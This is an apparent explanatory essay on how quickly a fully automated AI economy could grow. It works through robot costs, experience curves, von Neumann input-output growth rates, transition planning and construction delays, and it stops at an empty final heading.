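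Robots would make up only a small share of the capital that manufacturing needs. Three million robots running nonstop would work as many hours as thirteen million people working 2,000 hours a year. At $30,000 each, the robots would cost $90 billion, or less than 2% of the capital that manufacturing already uses. At ten times the price, they would cost $900 billion, and the payback time for manufacturing as a whole would rise from 2.1 years to 2.4. This supports Binder's claim that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would hardly change the growth rate. *The AI industrial explosion* also finds that even if labour cost nothing, growth would depend on how fast physical capital can expand. A six-week payback is good evidence that investors would rush to buy robots, but the speed of growth depends far more on the rest of the factory.

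### Experience curves

All these estimates hold technology fixed, apart from better management by AI. In practice, things usually get cheaper as people make more of them. Theodore Wright noticed this in aircraft production in 1936, and the pattern is called Wright's law or the experience curve. In the notation of *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017), unit cost is proportional to z^(−α), where z is cumulative production. Each doubling of z cuts the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−α), and halving the cost takes m = 1/α doublings.

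If a machine costs half as much to make, the same output can build twice as many, so A doubles and the growth rate roughly doubles. Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy data on m for robots, so they collected figures for other sectors. The last column below converts each figure into the fall in cost per doubling.

| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost (m) | Fall in cost per doubling |
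|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Moore's law | 0.2 | 97% |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Robots (ARK Invest, no raw data) | 1 | 50% |

From this they conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

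The rows measure progress against either production or research effort. The first four use production and come from Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013). *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* gathered cost and production data for 62 technologies. The figures for the whole economy, Moore's law and agriculture come from Bloom and colleagues, who measured research effort. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge this difference and assume that robot research would double whenever the number of robots did. The difference probably explains why Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip performance, looks so extreme. Chips have improved about five times as fast as the research effort behind them has grown, but the number of transistors made has grown enormously. The data from Nagy and colleagues include transistors and memory chips, and hardware production has to at least double for the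 cost to halve.

### Whether making more is what lowers costs

A technology's cost may fall for reasons that have little to do with how much of it is made. Nagy and colleagues found that a rule in which cost drops by a fixed percentage every year forecasts almost as well as Wright's law. When production grows at a steady percentage rate, cumulative production doubles at regular intervals, so the two rules predict the same thing. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) adds that because cumulative production is a running total, it smooths out the fluctuations that might distinguish the two rules.

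Which rule is right makes no difference to most forecasts, but it matters a great deal for self-replicating industry, which would fit decades' worth of doublings into a few years. Suppose a product's cumulative output has doubled every ten years, and its cost has fallen 20% with each doubling, or 2.2% a year. If cumulative output then doubles five times in five years, Wright's law predicts that the cost will fall by two-thirds. If the earlier decline depended only on time, the cost will fall by about a tenth.

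Data from the Second World War can help separate the effect of experience from the effect of time, because military orders rose and fell with events on the battlefield and not with prices. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses records of more than 500 American military products and monthly productivity figures for ships, aircraft and vehicles. Ford's output of one armoured car peaked in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, yet the hours needed to build each car kept falling. Across all the data, experience and time each accounted for about half of the fall in costs, with wide variation between products.

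If the same split applied to the table above, learning from production would need six doublings, not three, to halve costs across the whole economy. Even six may be too few, since experience built up unusually fast during the war and time probably accounted for a larger share of the fall in costs in peacetime. But forecasters of fast growth can reasonably reply that what Lafond and colleagues call a time trend includes knowledge arriving from other industries, which AI could also speed up.

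If an industry's labour is already almost free, falling costs raise its growth rate only when a machine takes less capital to make. Much of the wartime evidence is about hours of work per unit. Lafond and colleagues cite an earlier study of the Liberty ships, a standard wartime cargo vessel, which found that shipyards became more productive mostly because they got more equipment. Saving labour by adding equipment would not make an industry with almost free labour grow faster.

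Ilzetzki found that productivity in wartime aircraft plants rose most where capacity was tightest. An industry growing as fast as it can would always be short of capacity, so it would have the same incentive to improve. But the aircraft plants raised productivity partly by outsourcing and reducing absenteeism, and a self-sufficient industry staffed by robots could do neither.

### From a year to a day

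Suppose even so that the growth rate doubles every time capital doubles m times. If the first doubling takes T years, the first m doublings take mT years in all, the next m take half as long, and the m after that half as long again. The total is

mT × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2mT.

If T is one year and m is 3, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into six years. If costs fall smoothly instead of in steps, the limit comes after about 1.44mT, or 4.3 years. Davidson lists infinite output in a finite time as one objection to such models. The usual answer is that the formula applies only until something runs out, so its useful result is how fast industry would be doubling by then.

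Davidson and Hadshar say the doubling time would drop below a day before robots filled the Earth. For the doubling time to fall from a year to a day, the growth rate must double about 8.5 times. If each of those doublings takes m doublings of the stock, the stock must double about 8.5m times, which multiplies it by 365^m.

| Doublings before the growth rate doubles (m) | Time limit, in steps | Doublings to get from a year to a day | Growth in the stock |
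|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 9 | 365-fold |
| 3 | 6 years | 26 | 50 million-fold |
| 5 | 10 years | 43 | 6 trillion-fold |

Experience curves seldom cover that much growth. The records that Nagy and colleagues used run for 10 to 39 years, and output growing by 10% a year doubles fewer than six times in 39 years.

Energy limits the number of robots in this calculation. Davidson and Hadshar assume the robots can use 5% of the sunlight that hits the Earth, or 10^16 watts. That would run 100 trillion robots at 100 watts each, about what a human body uses. Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots existed when they wrote, so the number could grow a billionfold. In their middle case, m = 3, the doubling time falls below a day as claimed, with room for a further 20-fold increase in robots. The claim fails in their cautious case, m = 5, where the doubling time falls only to about six days, as their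 appendix shows. It holds for values of m up to 3.5. Starting from today's 5 million industrial robots, the doubling time stops at about 32 hours even in the middle case.

A more serious difficulty is that the calculation starts from robots alone. Humanoid robots can multiply a billionfold because there are hardly any now, but the mines, power plants and factories that would have to multiply with them already exist in large numbers. Davidson and Hadshar warn that their calculation leaves out this other capital, which might also get cheaper more slowly. Including it changes the answer a great deal, because energy use has far less room to grow than the number of robots. According to Trammell and Korinek, people already use energy at nearly one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. A budget of 5% of sunlight is therefore about 250 times present use, and the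 full 10^16 watts is about 500 times.

If energy use grows in step with industry, that leaves room for only eight or nine doublings. With m = 3, the figure for the whole economy, the doubling time would fall from a year to between 46 and 58 days. It would stay above three months with m = 5 and come close to a day only with m = 1. More efficient machines would leave room for further doublings, but with m = 3, each halving of energy use per unit of industry would shorten the final doubling time by only about a fifth.

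## The fastest growth rate that industry data allow

Governments publish the data needed to calculate growth industry by industry. In 2026, Binder used the US data to calculate that a fully automated economy with the production methods of 2017 could double in roughly a year.

### What every industry buys

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry per unit of its output. The column for aluminium smelting lists the electricity, ore and machining needed to make a dollar's worth of aluminium, and the column for aircraft in turn includes aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s. Binder recounts that in 1945 Leontief used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how quickly industry could mobilise for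 a war with the Soviet Union.

The Census Bureau surveys American businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis assembles the tables. This takes so long that the latest detailed set covers 2017. *The AI industrial explosion* uses 398 industries from that set.

A steel mill buys ore and electricity and uses them up, but it also needs a furnace that lasts for decades. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry holds and how fast they wear out. Binder adds the roads, water systems and public power utilities that private firms rely on, which raises their total value from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

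### Von Neumann's balance

Before lecturing on self-copying machines, von Neumann had worked out how to find the fastest rate at which an economy can expand. The method starts from what happens to a year's output. Industries use up some of it in making other goods, put some into replacing worn-out capital, and install the rest as new capital. If every industry grows at the same rate g, each must add g times its existing capital every year. For every good, then,

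output = intermediate inputs + replacement of worn-out capital + g × capital stock required.

For many industries at once, this becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gBx,

where x lists the yearly output of each industry. The tables A, D and B give what one unit of output requires: A holds the goods it uses up, D the yearly replacements, and B the stock of capital. Nobody consumes anything in this version, and there is no foreign trade.

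Suppose an economy has only two industries, machines and energy, and machines never wear out. To make 1 unit of machines a year, the machine industry needs a stock of 1 unit of machines and uses up 0.5 units of energy. To make 1 unit of energy a year, the energy industry needs a stock of 2 units of machines and uses up 0.1 units of its own energy.

For each unit of machines made, the economy needs an amount of energy E that satisfies E = 0.5 + 0.1E, so E is 0.556. The stock of machines needed to produce both is 1 + 2 × 0.556, or 2.11 units. One new unit a year added to a stock of 2.11 gives

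g = 1 / 2.11 ≈ 0.47,

a doubling time of about 1.5 years. The economy cannot grow any faster than this for long. At g = 0.5, it would have to install 1.06 units of new machines for every unit it made.

Over half the machines in this economy are in the energy industry. If each unit of energy needed half as much capital, the total stock would be 1.56 units, g would rise to about 0.64, and the doubling time would fall to 1.1 years. If energy came from outside and required none of the economy's machines, g would be 1 and the doubling time would be a little over eight months.

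Leaving out suppliers in this way helps explain some of the fastest published estimates. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, the economist Robin Hanson observes that factories can usually double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months. He concludes that an economy whose factories could also replace their workers might double every month or so. But such a factory buys its steel, power and buildings from industries that expand much more slowly, and those industries would have to double too.

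The problem has the same form with 398 industries, but solving it takes a computer. Mathematicians call g an eigenvalue of the balance equation and x its eigenvector, a list of outputs that keeps the same proportions as it grows. A theorem shows that only one value of g allows positive output in every industry, and that no other mix of industries can sustain a higher rate. This g is the von Neumann growth rate, and x is the fastest-growing mix.

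The same calculation also gives prices. In the two-industry economy, both industries earn the same return, 47% a year, if a unit of energy sells for 1.05 times as much as a unit of machines. Interest rates in the fastest-growing economy equal its growth rate, so tying up capital costs far more than it does today.

### About a year to double

*The AI industrial explosion* first treats labour as free, then adds the cost of the robots and computers that would replace it. The yearly growth rates depend on how many hours plants run.

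| Running hours | Free labour | Central cost of robots and computing | Ten times that cost | Doubling time at central cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As surveyed | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 1.2 years |
| Same shifts, no idle machines | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.97 years |
| Round the clock, with normal stoppages | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.88 years |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 0.55 years |

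Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two rows, because robots could change tools and do maintenance faster than people, but furnaces would still need to cool and cutting tools would still wear out. Longer hours might also wear machines out sooner. If all wear rose in proportion to output, the free-labour rate would fall from 0.85 to about 0.83 in the third row and from 1.38 to 1.29 in the last. Allowing for construction delays and costlier mining and energy has a larger effect, lowering the 0.79 in the third row to 0.59.

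Labour costs little at the central estimate because one machine does the work of many people. Binder's $30,000 robot can work the hours of about four people, so it costs roughly $7,500 per worker. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including the building, cooling and power supply. Binder calculates that it could do the thinking of about 130 workers, which comes to $3,300 per worker. The calculation relies on Joseph Carlsmith's (2020) estimate that a quadrillion operations a second would probably be enough to match a human brain.

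At ten times the cost, the doubling time at current hours rises from 1.2 years to 2.1. This increase is larger than Binder later suggested, and larger than the one calculated from the manufacturing accounts. That calculation left out computers, the replacement of worn-out robots, and construction. Construction employs many people with relatively little equipment, so replacing its workers adds a lot to its capital.

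AI could need even more than ten times as much computing, since Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's computing power spans four orders of magnitude. In a reply to a reader, posted under the name djbinder, Binder accepted that AI needing a thousand times as much computing could be a strong drag on growth. Replacing each worker would then require over $3 million of data-centre capital. Binder doesn't expect such costs to last, since the price of running AI at a given level of ability keeps falling.

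The fastest-growing economy would look very different from the present one. *The AI industrial explosion* gives these shares of output:

| Industry | Share today | Share in the fastest-growing mix |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
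| Robot manufacturing | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

The first six industries produce about a tenth of American output now and would produce three-fifths of it then. Machinery's share would be 16 times what it is today, while robots and data centres together would make up less than 2% of output. Binder warns against taking the exact shares literally, because they are based on today's prices, which would change as the economy did. The second part of *The AI industrial explosion* covers the shift from today's mix of industries to that one. The economy would grow more slowly during the shift because it would start with too few plants that make machinery and metals.

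### Growth when people consume part of the output

All these rates assume that industry reinvests everything. Suppose instead that it replaces its worn-out capital, reinvests a share s of what remains, and leaves the rest for people to consume. Its growth rate is then

g = s × von Neumann growth rate,

as long as we value goods at the prices of the fastest-growing economy. In the two-industry example, people might take 0.95 units of energy for themselves for every unit of machines that industry makes. At a price of 1.05, that energy is worth as much as the machines, so s is one-half. Growth halves to 0.24 and the doubling time lengthens from 1.5 years to 2.9.

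In the AK model the same choice cut growth by more than half, because replacements had to come out of the reinvested half first.

Binder estimates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, as would the goods and services reaching people. Doubling in 20 months means a growth rate of g = 0.42 per year, so reinvesting all output would give the maximum rate, about 0.83. The estimate therefore seems to assume that plants run round the clock.

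How much people would choose to reinvest is harder to say. Economists often approach the question with a model by Frank Ramsey, in which a single planner weighs consumption now against more consumption later. The best growth rate is

g = (r − ρ) / η,

where r is the von Neumann growth rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When ρ is small, the planner reinvests a share of about 1/η. *The AI industrial explosion* cites a survey of more than 200 economists whose average value for η was 1.35, which implies reinvesting about three-quarters. Other estimates go up to 2, which implies half. In Binder's illustration, the rate of 0.59 that remains after delays and resource costs falls to 0.32, for a doubling time of 2.2 years.

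No single planner would make this decision, and rivalry would push reinvestment up. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.80 a year by reinvesting everything, but one reinvests only half, the other will be more than twice as large after two years and seven times as large after five. The threat of war or some other catastrophe would push reinvestment down, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not see. In Ramsey's formula, this raises ρ.

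### Methods suited to cheap labour

Binder considers the 2017 rates conservative because American firms chose their methods when labour was expensive and capital was cheap. The third part of the series estimates how much faster industry could grow if it changed its methods but used only techniques that exist or have existed. Its central range is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

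The calculation starts from a growth rate of 0.68, for plants running round the clock with building delays cut to the shortest demonstrated. The first change removes everything that exists only because people work there, such as offices, canteens, payroll departments and drivers' cabs, and raises the rate to 0.88. Office space accounts for the largest savings. Binder has more confidence in this change than in the others.

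Better management adds less. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder assumes that AI could close only a third of that gap, and that half of the resulting gain would save only labour, which is already almost free.

Cheaper, less durable equipment could matter more. Suppose a building costs $100 and loses 3% of its value a year, while a flimsier one that does the same job costs $60 and loses 20%. With interest at 5%, the yearly cost is $8 for the first and $15 for the second, so firms choose the durable building. With interest at 70%, the yearly costs are $73 and $54, so they choose the flimsier one. An economy that doubles every year will be about a thousand times larger in ten years, so it gains little from a building that lasts that long.

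It is uncertain how far real equipment could go in this direction. Whatever the interest rate, foundations must carry their load and power lines must carry their current. Binder's upper estimates use limits that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proposed for each type of capital. These limits are not based on measurements.

Finally, industries could use more labour and less of everything else. Binder estimates that robots and computers would do a worker's job for about 8% of the wage. In the central case, half of all industries then cut their other equipment per unit of output by more than half. Economists have measured this kind of substitution only for small wage changes, so applying their results to a 92% fall in the cost of labour is a large extrapolation.

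### Why the methods of 1947 allow faster growth

American input-output tables go back to 1947, so Binder could also measure how much labour and capital industry actually used when labour was cheaper. With free labour, the 1947 economy could have grown more than twice as fast as the 2017 economy.

Seven decades of technical progress separate the two, but most of that progress in manufacturing replaced workers with machines. This raised output per worker and also the amount of capital behind each unit of output. When labour is free, only the increase in capital per unit of output affects the von Neumann growth rate.

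Two hypothetical steel mills have the same output. The old one has 50 workers and $10 million of equipment, and the modern one has five workers and $15 million of equipment. If a worker costs $70,000 a year, the modern mill saves over $3 million in annual wages for an extra $5 million of equipment, so any owner would choose it. But if about $11,000 worth of robots and computers replaced each worker, the old mill would need $10.5 million of capital in total and the modern one $15.1 million. An economy of old mills could then grow about 40% faster, other things being equal.

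The economy of 1947 made no robots or AI chips, so Binder imagines five islands that use the methods of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017, with the 2017 island supplying robots and computing to the others. The islands trade only the 97 goods, out of 398, that are similar enough to compare across the decades. An optimisation program finds the cheapest source for each. Each island must use its own year's methods for everything it doesn't trade, so a 1972 aluminium smelter also relies on 1972 construction and 1972 law firms. In the result, the oldest islands make much of the heavy industrial output, and the 1987 island makes most of the machinery.

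| Methods (round-the-clock running, shortest delays) | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without what exists only for human workers | 0.88 | 9 months |
| Also better management, short-lived capital and more labour | 1.28–1.41 | 6–6.5 months |
| Best of five years, only goods comparable in physical units, nothing for human workers | 1.12 | 7 months |
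| Best of five years, all 97 goods, with better management and short-lived capital too | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 months |

The fourth row has the firmest basis of those that use old methods, because a kilowatt-hour is the same in any year and a tonne of a basic metal is nearly the same. For many of the other goods, Binder had to compare inflation-adjusted sales, which are a poor guide to whether a 1987 machine can do the job of a 2017 one.

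The 1947 figures also understate how much capital factories would have needed in normal times. Shortages after the war kept factories from adding as much capacity as they wanted, so they ran what they had unusually hard. Binder applies the 2017 adjustment for longer running hours to every year, which probably counts some of the same gain twice for 1947.

### Testing the method

Fixed recipes are the most obvious weakness of input-output analysis, since a firm can often replace one input with another. This makes the estimated growth rate partly conservative, because firms would switch inputs only when it helped them. But the recipes describe the average existing plant, and the next plant may have a worse site or poorer ore. Leontief's success with steel shows that recipes can hold for five years in an economy whose mix of industries stays roughly the same. It is weaker evidence that they would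 hold in an economy where the machinery industry's share is 16 times what it is now.

The choice of units does not affect g. If we counted energy in units half as large, the numbers in the two-industry example would change, but g would still be 0.47. Converting tonnes into dollars is also just a change of units, provided that all buyers get the same good at the same price. Dollar figures become a problem when one heading covers different goods, since spending on electronics may be for phones or for lathe controllers.

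The estimated growth rate may also be too high because *The AI industrial explosion* uses official figures for the net capital stock, which value a half-worn machine at much less than a new one. If the old machine still produces nearly as much as it did when new, these figures understate the cost of adding the same capacity. This matters in a fast-growing economy, where nearly all capital is new. If new capacity cost 1.5 times as much as the net figures imply, and nothing else changed, the free-labour rate would fall from 0.61 to 0.41 and the doubling time would rise from 1.1 years to 1.7.

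The data also lack the 398-industry detail where it would help most, in how much capital each industry uses. Those figures are broken down into only about 70 broad industries, so the calculation assigns makers of machine tools the same capital per dollar of output as makers of lawnmowers and other machinery.

Binder checked the result against 17 other rich countries, using tables with 45 industries each. Excluding Ireland and Britain, whose data have known distortions, growth rates with free labour range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, which correspond to doubling times of 1.8 and 1.0 years. The average rate is 0.54, the same as the United States rate on these tables. The more detailed US tables give 0.61. Binder attributes the gap to averaging within broad industries and expects finer tables to raise the other countries' rates too, but the two US calculations also use different data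 on capital.

This agreement shows that the result does not depend on a quirk of American accounts, but it is little evidence of whether any of these countries could make everything it needs. Greece scores 0.51, ahead of Germany and Japan, which export machine tools to the rest of the world. The method assumes a closed economy, so it treats imported goods as if local industry could make them with local methods. That assumption is right for the world as a whole, but the most advanced machines come from a few specialised firms, and no national table shows what it would take to copy those firms.

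Averages could hide a bottleneck of this kind. One reader suggested that the most advanced chips would delay the doubling of everything else, since their factories are complex and slow to build. Binder, writing as djbinder, replied that chip-making is a small part of the capital required, so the economy could make up for long delays by building more chip-making capacity. Binder also conceded that the tables might hide a bottleneck inside a larger industry. An industry's small size is weak evidence that it won't limit growth, since a shortage of one essential part can delay growth however little the part costs.

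### Possible or likely

In September 2026, Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, and raised a broader objection. He thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible but had said very little about how likely it is.

This describes the calculation correctly. The calculation assumes a robot that can do any manual job for $30,000 and AI good enough to run it. The tables contain no information on when either will exist, or on whether governments would let automated industry spread. Binder argues, as a judgement about politics, that bans would fail because a country that allowed the robots would become vastly richer than its neighbours within a few years.

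Binder's main claim in *The AI industrial explosion* is that if machines can do all the work, no combination of scarce resources and construction delays can bring growth down to the few percentage points that most economists expect. Like 80,000 Hours, Binder concludes that anyone who predicts slow growth is in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. Binder allows that this prediction may be right, but calls it a claim about technology rather than economics.

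A recent forecast by two growth economists largely fits that description. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, which is preliminary work, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that "weak links", the tasks that improve slowly, hold back everything that depends on them. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) summarises their results as output 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps becoming detectable after 2100. An economy that doubled every year would grow by 4% in three weeks. The two forecasts differ so much because Jones and Tonetti expect weak links to persist for decades, whereas Binder's calculation starts when none remain.

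The input-output calculation measures physical output, and Binder does not convert it into GDP, which most economists forecast. As machines multiplied, their prices would fall, and people might spend much of their income on services they prefer to get from other people. Physical production could then double every year while measured GDP grew much more slowly.

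## Building the first automated industry: the transition and its delays

The maximum growth rate applies only to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, and no economy has that mix. In the United States, machinery's share of output would have to grow 16-fold and that of primary metals 11-fold. Only about 13% of GDP goes into buildings and equipment, including housing, while the country's capital is worth roughly three years of GDP. At that rate of investment, if capital and GDP grew together, they would take 16 years to double even if nothing wore out. An automated economy might double every year, but it would first have to build the industries that make machines.

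### A seed inside a larger economy

Binder models this period in two ways. The simpler model places a new, fully automated sector beside the ordinary economy. The sector reinvests everything it makes, so its capital K grows at the von Neumann rate g. Investors also give it a fraction f of the ordinary economy's yearly output Y, which stays constant. Its capital then grows by

K′ = gK + fY

a year. Starting from nothing, it reaches

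K = (fY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

after t years. Let c be the capital needed for each unit of yearly output. The sector produces as much as the ordinary economy once K equals cY, and at that point total output has doubled. Solving for t gives

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gc/f).

With c = 3, roughly today's ratio, total output doubles after this many years:

| Share of GDP invested (f) | g = 0.3 | g = 0.6 | g = 1.2 |
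|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 1% | 15.0 | 8.7 | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 22.7 | 12.5 | 6.8 |

At g = 0.6, cutting f from 13% to 0.1% less than triples the wait, because the sector builds most of its final capital itself. At f = 13%, investors put in about 0.6 years' worth of GDP before the sector catches up, which is a fifth of the capital it then has. At f = 0.1%, they supply less than half a percent of that capital. Each tenfold cut in f adds only the time the sector needs to grow tenfold, which is 3.8 years at g = 0.6. Halving g nearly doubles the wait when f is small, because it slows every generation of machines. In the United States, 0.1% of GDP is about $30 billion a year, which a few large companies could afford without a national programme.

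The formula overstates the catch-up time in one respect, by setting c at 3. A sector that grows at 0.6 a year from its own output must produce 0.6 units a year for each unit of capital, after replacing what wears out. It therefore needs c of about 1.7, and at f = 13% it would catch up in 3.6 years.

In other respects the formula is too optimistic. The 13% is nearly everything the country spends on physical capital, and most of that replaces worn-out buildings and machines. If all of it went to the automated sector, the ordinary economy would shrink. The formula also assumes that investors can turn any part of GDP into machines, but today's economy makes too few of them. And a small sector could not run its own steel mill or chip plant efficiently, so it would grow at g only while outside suppliers kept up.

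### Planning the change industry by industry

The second model drops the separate sector and follows 71 industries instead of the full 398, which would take too long to compute. The coarser data lower the maximum growth rate slightly, from 0.56 to 0.53 at current running hours and from 0.79 to 0.71 when industries run round the clock.

In the model, an imaginary planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. Each industry can produce only as much as its equipment allows. Its output must first supply other industries, replace what wears out and meet consumption, and only the remainder can become new capital. Consumption and foreign trade are assumed to stay at today's levels and production methods as they were in 2017, and robots and AI are assumed to be able to do all the work from the start.

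The planner also needs a goal, such as having as much electricity as possible in ten years, or as many shoes. The turnpike theorem, a result from the 1950s, shows why the choice makes little difference until near the end. *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (2025) credits the name to the economist Paul Samuelson and two co-authors, who were studying von Neumann's growth model. *The turnpike property in finite-dimensional nonlinear optimal control* (2014) reprints their description of steady maximum growth as "exactly like a turnpike paralleled by a network of minor roads", where the turnpike, or motorway, is the fastest-growing mix of industries. On a long trip, a driver saves time by joining the motorway even if the trip neither starts nor ends on it. Likewise, a planner who wants shoes in ten years should first expand machinery, metals and construction, let them multiply, and build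 shoe factories only near the end.

Binder's planner therefore aims for the largest possible economy with the fastest-growing mix at the final date. Over short periods the goal matters more. Samuelson and his co-authors warned that the best route between two nearby towns may never touch the motorway. Similarly, a government that wanted as many drones as possible within a year might do better to convert its existing factories. The theorem also doesn't specify how long an economy takes to reach the fastest-growing mix. *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* describes the best path as matching maximum growth "apart from an initial transient". For an economy starting from today's mix, that transient lasts several years.

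### Energy doubles last

In the planner's solution, output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the economy now makes so little of them that shifting a small share of resources raises output a lot. Construction takes somewhat longer. Energy is slowest, because it is already a large industry and power plants need a lot of capital. Binder uses the output of electricity and other utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size, because every industry needs energy. The table shows how many years that output takes to grow.

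| Conditions | Twofold | Fourfold | Eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Central cost of robots and computing | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Central cost, running round the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

With central cost estimates and current operating hours, the first doubling takes 4.3 years, the second 1.9 and the third 1.5, which is close to the 1.3 years implied by the maximum growth rate. An economy that grew at the maximum rate from the first day would be almost ten times its original size after 4.3 years, while the planner's economy would only have doubled its energy. By the third doubling, the planner's economy is 3.8 years behind, and the gap is barely widening. A forecast that assumes the maximum rate from the start is therefore about four years too early, or two years if plants run round the clock.

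Running hours matter a lot here because longer hours get more output from existing machines, while the cost of robots hardly matters. Power plants already run most of the time, so the gain probably comes largely from industries such as construction, where crews work about 40 of the week's 168 hours, according to data in *The AI industrial explosion*.

The 2.4-year figure assumes every plant moves to continuous operation immediately, but at that point there are hardly any robots to staff the extra shifts. In the model, the number of robots passes 20 million only around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Until there are enough robots, people would have to work many of the night and weekend shifts. Binder thinks factory employment might rise during the boom.

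### Saving more and dismantling what exists

With consumption frozen, the planner reinvests over 60% of output by the second year and nearly 90% by the fourth. Few populations would accept that for long. In the model, consumption cannot rise from the first day, because several industries currently sell their entire surplus to consumers and need time to expand. Binder therefore also tried limiting the share of output the planner may reinvest, while keeping consumption at or above its present level.

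If production runs round the clock, energy output doubles in 2.4 years with no limit on reinvestment and in 2.6 years if the planner can reinvest at most half of all output. A limit of 30% raises this to 3.8 years, and a limit of 20% to just under six. Reinvesting more than about 70% brings no further gain. In steady growth, by contrast, halving the reinvested share halves the growth rate. In the first years, much of the economy's output is services such as haircuts, restaurant meals and medical care, which can't be turned into machinery, so the limit starts to matter only once the economy makes enough machines to have a real choice about how much to reinvest.

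The United States also has roughly $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, much of it in industries that rapid growth would not need. Binder let the planner demolish any of it and reuse part of its materials and components. Even with an unrealistically high share recovered, this saved at most a few months, because people were still using most of these assets and a large part was housing, which is of little use for making steel. Postponing purchases of cars, appliances and other durable goods had a negligible effect because they make up less than 2% of consumption.

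### From a planner to investors

Real economies have no such planner, so investors would have to move the resources. Binder expects investors to outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, because an automated factory would cost little more than an ordinary one and need no staff. Physical goods would become more expensive at first, which would bring idle factories back into use and lead some households and firms to postpone purchases. The planner orders roughly the same changes directly.

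Investors might not coordinate so well. The MIT economist Ricardo Caballero describes a model in which an economy with AI can settle at either a low or a high level of capital, and rational investors starting at the low level stay there. A period of overvalued shares can move the economy to the high level by funding a surge of investment. If investors learn the shares' true value too soon, the transition fails, even though the technology is real.

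The two accounts differ mainly in how profitable the first machines are. If an automated factory earned back its cost in two years, investors would hardly need a bubble to build one. Caballero's problem is more serious if early robots are expensive or unreliable and become profitable only after industry has built many of them. A crash before then could stretch the transition well beyond the planner's four years.

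### How a fixed delay limits growth

So far, every new machine has started work as soon as the economy paid for it. In reality there is a lag between committing resources to new capital and getting anything from it. Suppose each unit of capital makes a units of new capital a year, but new capital takes L years to enter service. Then

K′(t) = a × K(t − L),

because the capital entering service today came from the factories that were working L years ago. If K grows at a steady rate g, it was smaller by a factor of e^(−gL) at that time, so

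g = a × e^(−gL).

The unknown g appears on both sides of the equation, but it is easy to find by trial and error. With no lag, g equals a. With a = 0.8 and a one-year lag, g is 0.49, since 0.8 × e^(−0.49) is also 0.49. The doubling time rises from 10 months to 17. If factories were much more productive, with a = 5, they would double in under two months without a lag. A one-year lag cuts g to 1.33, so they would double every six months. With this lag, making factories six times as productive raises the growth rate only 2.7-fold.

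| New capital per unit of capital per year (a) | Doubling time, no lag | Lag of 3 months | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 months | 12 months | 14 months | 17 months |
| 2 | 4 months | 6 months | 7 months | 10 months |
| 5 | 1.7 months | 3 months | 4 months | 6 months |

When growth is slow, only a small part of an economy's capital is under construction, but the share rises as growth speeds up. With a one-year lag, unfinished capital is 39% of all committed capital at a = 0.8 and 73% at a = 5. At the higher value, the economy gains more from finishing buildings sooner than from better machines. Anyone who estimates a doubling time of weeks therefore has to show that a factory can be built in weeks.

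Economists have studied the same structure under the name time-to-build. *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025) describes Bambi's 2008 version, which adds a fixed delay to the AK model and lets people choose how much to consume. It also notes that uneven investment in the past makes today's capital stock uneven. A sudden rush to build robot factories would therefore add no capacity for a while and then add a lot at once, and this unevenness could recur in later rounds of building.

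The delay slows growth less if some capital arrives early. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) spread the arrival of new capital over time, so that some becomes productive almost at once and some only after years. They call the resulting loss of growth minor, which is true at the growth rates they consider. Under their assumption the formula becomes g × (1 + gL) = a, where L is now the average delay. An average delay of one year lowers a growth rate of 0.3 by a fifth, but lowers a growth rate of 5 by almost two-thirds, to 1.8. A fixed one-year delay would lower the latter further, to 1.33. A mixture of quick and slow equipment probably describes a whole economy better than a single lag, but an individual factory still can't start until all its essential parts, such as its machines and roof, are in place.

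### How long the building takes

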